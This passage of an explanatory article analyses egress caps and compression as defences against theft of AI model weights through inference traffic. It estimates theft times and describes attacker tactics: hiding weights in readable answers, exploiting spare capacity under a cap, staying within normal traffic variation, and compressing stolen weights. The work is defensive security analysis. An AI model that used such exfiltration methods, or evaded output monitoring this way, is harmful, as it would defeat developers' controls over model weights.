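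Even the most extreme method doesn't meet the limit in the SL4 example for the company as a whole, but combining compression with very small protected setups could meet it for each setup. Suppose a single server holds a 1 TB model and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. Its answers total about 860 MB a day, or 86 MB when compressed to a tenth of their size. That is 32 GB a year, which is within the 50 GB limit.

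A thief who controlled only that server would need 20 years to take 1 TB, even using its whole allowance. But the developer would need about 1,160 such servers to produce 1 TB of text a day before compression. If they all ran the same software, one flaw could give a thief access to all of them, and their combined allowance of about 160 GB a day would let the thief take 100 GB in 15 hours. A second cap on the whole building would help, but it would have to be at least as high as the building's total customer traffic.

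### What compression adds to the system

Compression complicates a simple defence, because every answer has to pass through a second model on each side of the boundary, and the two copies must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Small rounding differences between chips can make the probabilities differ, and one error can garble everything after it. This problem did not arise in many earlier studies because they compressed and decompressed the text on the same machine. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues restart the code after each block of text to limit how far an error spreads, but say the solution needs more work to be robust.

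The added complexity threatens the service more than it threatens the weights. A fault in the compression software could corrupt answers or use up the allowance too soon, but it couldn't raise a cap that separate hardware enforces. The bigger danger is that staff may want to bypass the cap to restore service if compression fails during a busy hour, because serving customers would then take up to ten times the bandwidth. A developer would need a fallback that leaves the cap in place, such as moving customers to a smaller model outside the boundary.

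The researchers sketch an arrangement of this kind, in which more capable models have stricter caps and less capable ones write the full text for customers. They note that this helps little if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, because the less capable models would then need the strictest caps too.

Compression helps less against a thief who hides weights in readable answers, because readable text can't hold much hidden data. The best compression achieved roughly 1.4 bits per token, and at that rate 1 TB of compact text can hide no more than about 90 GB. A developer that could ensure all its outbound traffic was natural text would get most of the benefit without compression. Compression enforces the same limit without requiring the developer to judge whether the text looks natural.

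### How much time a cap buys

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues classify thefts as fast, intermediate or slow. In Rinberg's later account, a cap should turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, and monitoring and response should then turn that into a slow one. Once a developer has some way of detecting theft, the thief has to choose between taking a lot and staying hidden.

By the estimates above, a cap on a public service can slow a theft enough to give defenders time to respond. A cap of 1 TB a day would stretch the theft of 100 GB from 80 seconds on a 10-gigabit-per-second link to 2.4 hours. Compressing the service's traffic to a tenth of its size would allow a cap of 100 GB a day, and the theft would then take a day. A well-prepared team could respond within a day, but only if an alarm went off soon after the theft began. Neither cap is low enough to stop a theft that no one notices.

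A commenter on Rinberg's proposal objected that these calculations assume the thief can use the whole allowance. To do that, the thief would have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, and the commenter thought someone would surely notice if all requests to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. On this view, the danger depends on how much spare capacity the cap leaves and how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg largely agreed, but saw the figures as a guaranteed minimum and suggested scaling them, so that a thief who controls a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long.

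Simple estimates give too little attention to spare capacity, which a thief can use without disrupting service to customers. Suppose compressed answers average 100 GB a day and the developer sets the cap at 150 GB to allow for busy days. A thief could then take an average of 50 GB a day, which adds up to 100 GB in two days or 1 TB in 20. Rinberg pointed to a standard technique that allows short bursts above the normal rate while capping the day's total. With this technique, the developer doesn't have to allow for the busiest minute all day, but the daily cap still has to leave room for the busiest day.

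Attackers can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, concluded from work on much smaller models than today's leading ones that an attacker could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss. If that held for a 1 TB model, the attacker would need to move only 10 to 63 GB, which would take 2.4 to 15 hours under a cap of 100 GB a day. The attacker's compression could therefore cancel much of what the developer gained from its own.

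Checking the model's answers may recover some of that time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that it could slow a thief who hides weights in the answers by a factor of more than 200. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) note in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a developer can never close this channel completely. Because such checks depend on detecting the theft, the cap still sets the maximum loss before anyone acts on an alarm.

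### Hard caps and detection

The factor of 7,300 and the times in the table apply to a hard cap. They don't apply to a detect-and-block control like the one Anthropic described in 2025, because such a control can let a large volume of normal answers through. Its main difficulty is telling theft apart from an ordinary change in demand.

High customer volume makes theft harder to detect. A thief who takes 10 GB a day will have 100 GB after ten days, but adds only 1% to the traffic of a service that sends out 1 TB a day, which could easily pass for normal variation. If compression has reduced the normal traffic to 100 GB a day, the same theft adds 10%. Compression could therefore also help Anthropic's kind of control, even if the company never set a hard cap near the level of customer demand. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues didn't test this.

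The objection that someone would notice a total failure of service also applies differently to the two controls. With a detect-and-block control, it means a thief can't take everything at once without setting off alarms, but it doesn't help catch a thief who stays within normal variation. A hard cap limits both kinds of theft, but it is useful against the slower kind only if the spare capacity is small.

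Anthropic's longer-term aim of rate limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult lies between the two, and doesn't require a cap nearly as low as 50 GB a year. Suppose one of ten sites normally sends 100 GB a day, compresses this to 10 GB and has a cap just above that. A thief who controlled the site would need nearly ten days to take 100 GB, even if they replaced every customer's answer with stolen data. That delay could be enough if Anthropic reliably detected intruders within a week. It would be far too short against the attackers RAND had in mind at SL4, who may stay hidden for years and could send the data out using the spare capacity under the cap.
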